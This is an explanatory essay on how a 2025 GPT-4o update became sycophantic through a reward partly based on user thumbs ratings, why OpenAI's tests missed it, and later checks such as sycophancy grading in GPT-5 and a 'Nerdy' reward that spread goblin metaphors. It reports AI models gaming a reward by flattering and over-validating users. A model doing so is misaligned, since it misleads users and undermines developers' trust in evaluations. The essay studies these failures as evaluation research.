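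### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, which it calls offline evaluations. It also runs safety tests and has experienced staff try the model by hand. In A/B tests, it gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

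The A/B tests also favoured the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it each day. The version was known inside the company as HH. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings. The tests were a poor check on the new reward signal, because a model that had learned to please the people who give ratings would probably do well on them whether or not its answers were honest.

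According to OpenAI, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion stayed out of the formal test results, but staff would then have identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's post suggests.

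OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI gave this explanation after a release in which it had changed several things at once. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the April post as thin, compared the May post to a good postmortem of a service outage. A postmortem can identify a likely cause, but confirming it takes an experiment, and OpenAI hasn't published one that changed only the ratings signal.

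That experiment would be to train copies of the model that differ only in the weight given to user ratings, then measure their sycophancy on new prompts. OpenAI may already have had some of these models, since it tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions for the April update. Scoring those candidates could show whether sycophancy rose with the weight on ratings.

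Employees also told the reporters that OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the company's public explanation, though both diagnoses come from OpenAI.

The previous version, which OpenAI released in late March and later restored, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. If the ratings signal was new in April, it can't explain sycophancy in March. However, in the April post OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way. The new signal more likely strengthened an existing tendency than created one.

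The experiment in which Gaebler and colleagues changed only the weights on political argument is much better evidence about cause than the GPT-4o case. But the GPT-4o case suggests that the same thing can happen in a commercial training process with many reward signals, where nobody intended to change the value in question.

OpenAI's training also differed from a loop without human input. The model trained on its own answers, but people's ratings contributed to the reward, and people's tastes don't automatically change with the model's weights, as a self-judge's preferences can. People's complaints also ended the episode. If nobody had been reading the answers, a shift in the balance of rewards could have kept pushing the model towards flattery for many rounds.

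### Which checks OpenAI adopted

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.

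The clearest evidence that OpenAI followed through is in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August. OpenAI graded GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal in training, in effect adding a term against flattery to the weighted sum. On an offline test where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, its replacement gpt-5-main 0.052, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

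The trait therefore moved in the direction of the new reward, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew in April. If the same grader supplied both the training reward and the offline score, the offline test may overstate the improvement.

OpenAI's later publications focus on related harms. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test sets that included one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 card for ChatGPT's default models, covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long simulated conversations. It has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it internally.

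Offline and live results also conflicted in that release. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on the simulated self-harm conversations, significantly worse than its predecessor's 0.967. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that undesirable responses had not increased in tests with real users. Counting bad responses is a much better check than asking whether users liked the model, but the company again released a model despite a worrying result from another kind of test.

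A newer method could catch a problem like the April 2025 update before release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. They used these answers to predict how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur after release, and the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The post doesn't list sycophancy among the 20. The method also replaces only one answer per conversation, so it could miss flattery that builds up over a long exchange.

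OpenAI has since made some alignment tests a condition of release within the company. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced these tests after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and applied them before staff could widely use Astra models as coding agents. The tests are weak evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about personality problems. It is unclear whether the volunteer alpha phase took place.

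Commercial pressure to please users also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. People at the company decide how much user approval counts in training, and goals like this give them a reason to give it more weight.

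### A reward for nerdiness and a rise in goblins

OpenAI has published more direct evidence about a much less serious trait. Its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

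To find the cause, staff compared answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. The reward was supposed to encourage a playful style, and creature words spread because they often appeared in playful answers. This is a case of trait hitchhiking in a deployed product. OpenAI has published no comparable measurement for flattery in GPT-4o.

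OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. The theory that treats each prompt separately can't explain this.

The model's answers also became training material. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and describes a feedback loop in which training a model on its own rewarded answers makes it more likely to repeat the habit. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so both the old reward and the recycled answers may have contributed.

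OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and says this reduced GPT-5.4 Thinking's use of creature words. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to the prompt, a stopgap similar to its change to GPT-4o's system prompt a year earlier.
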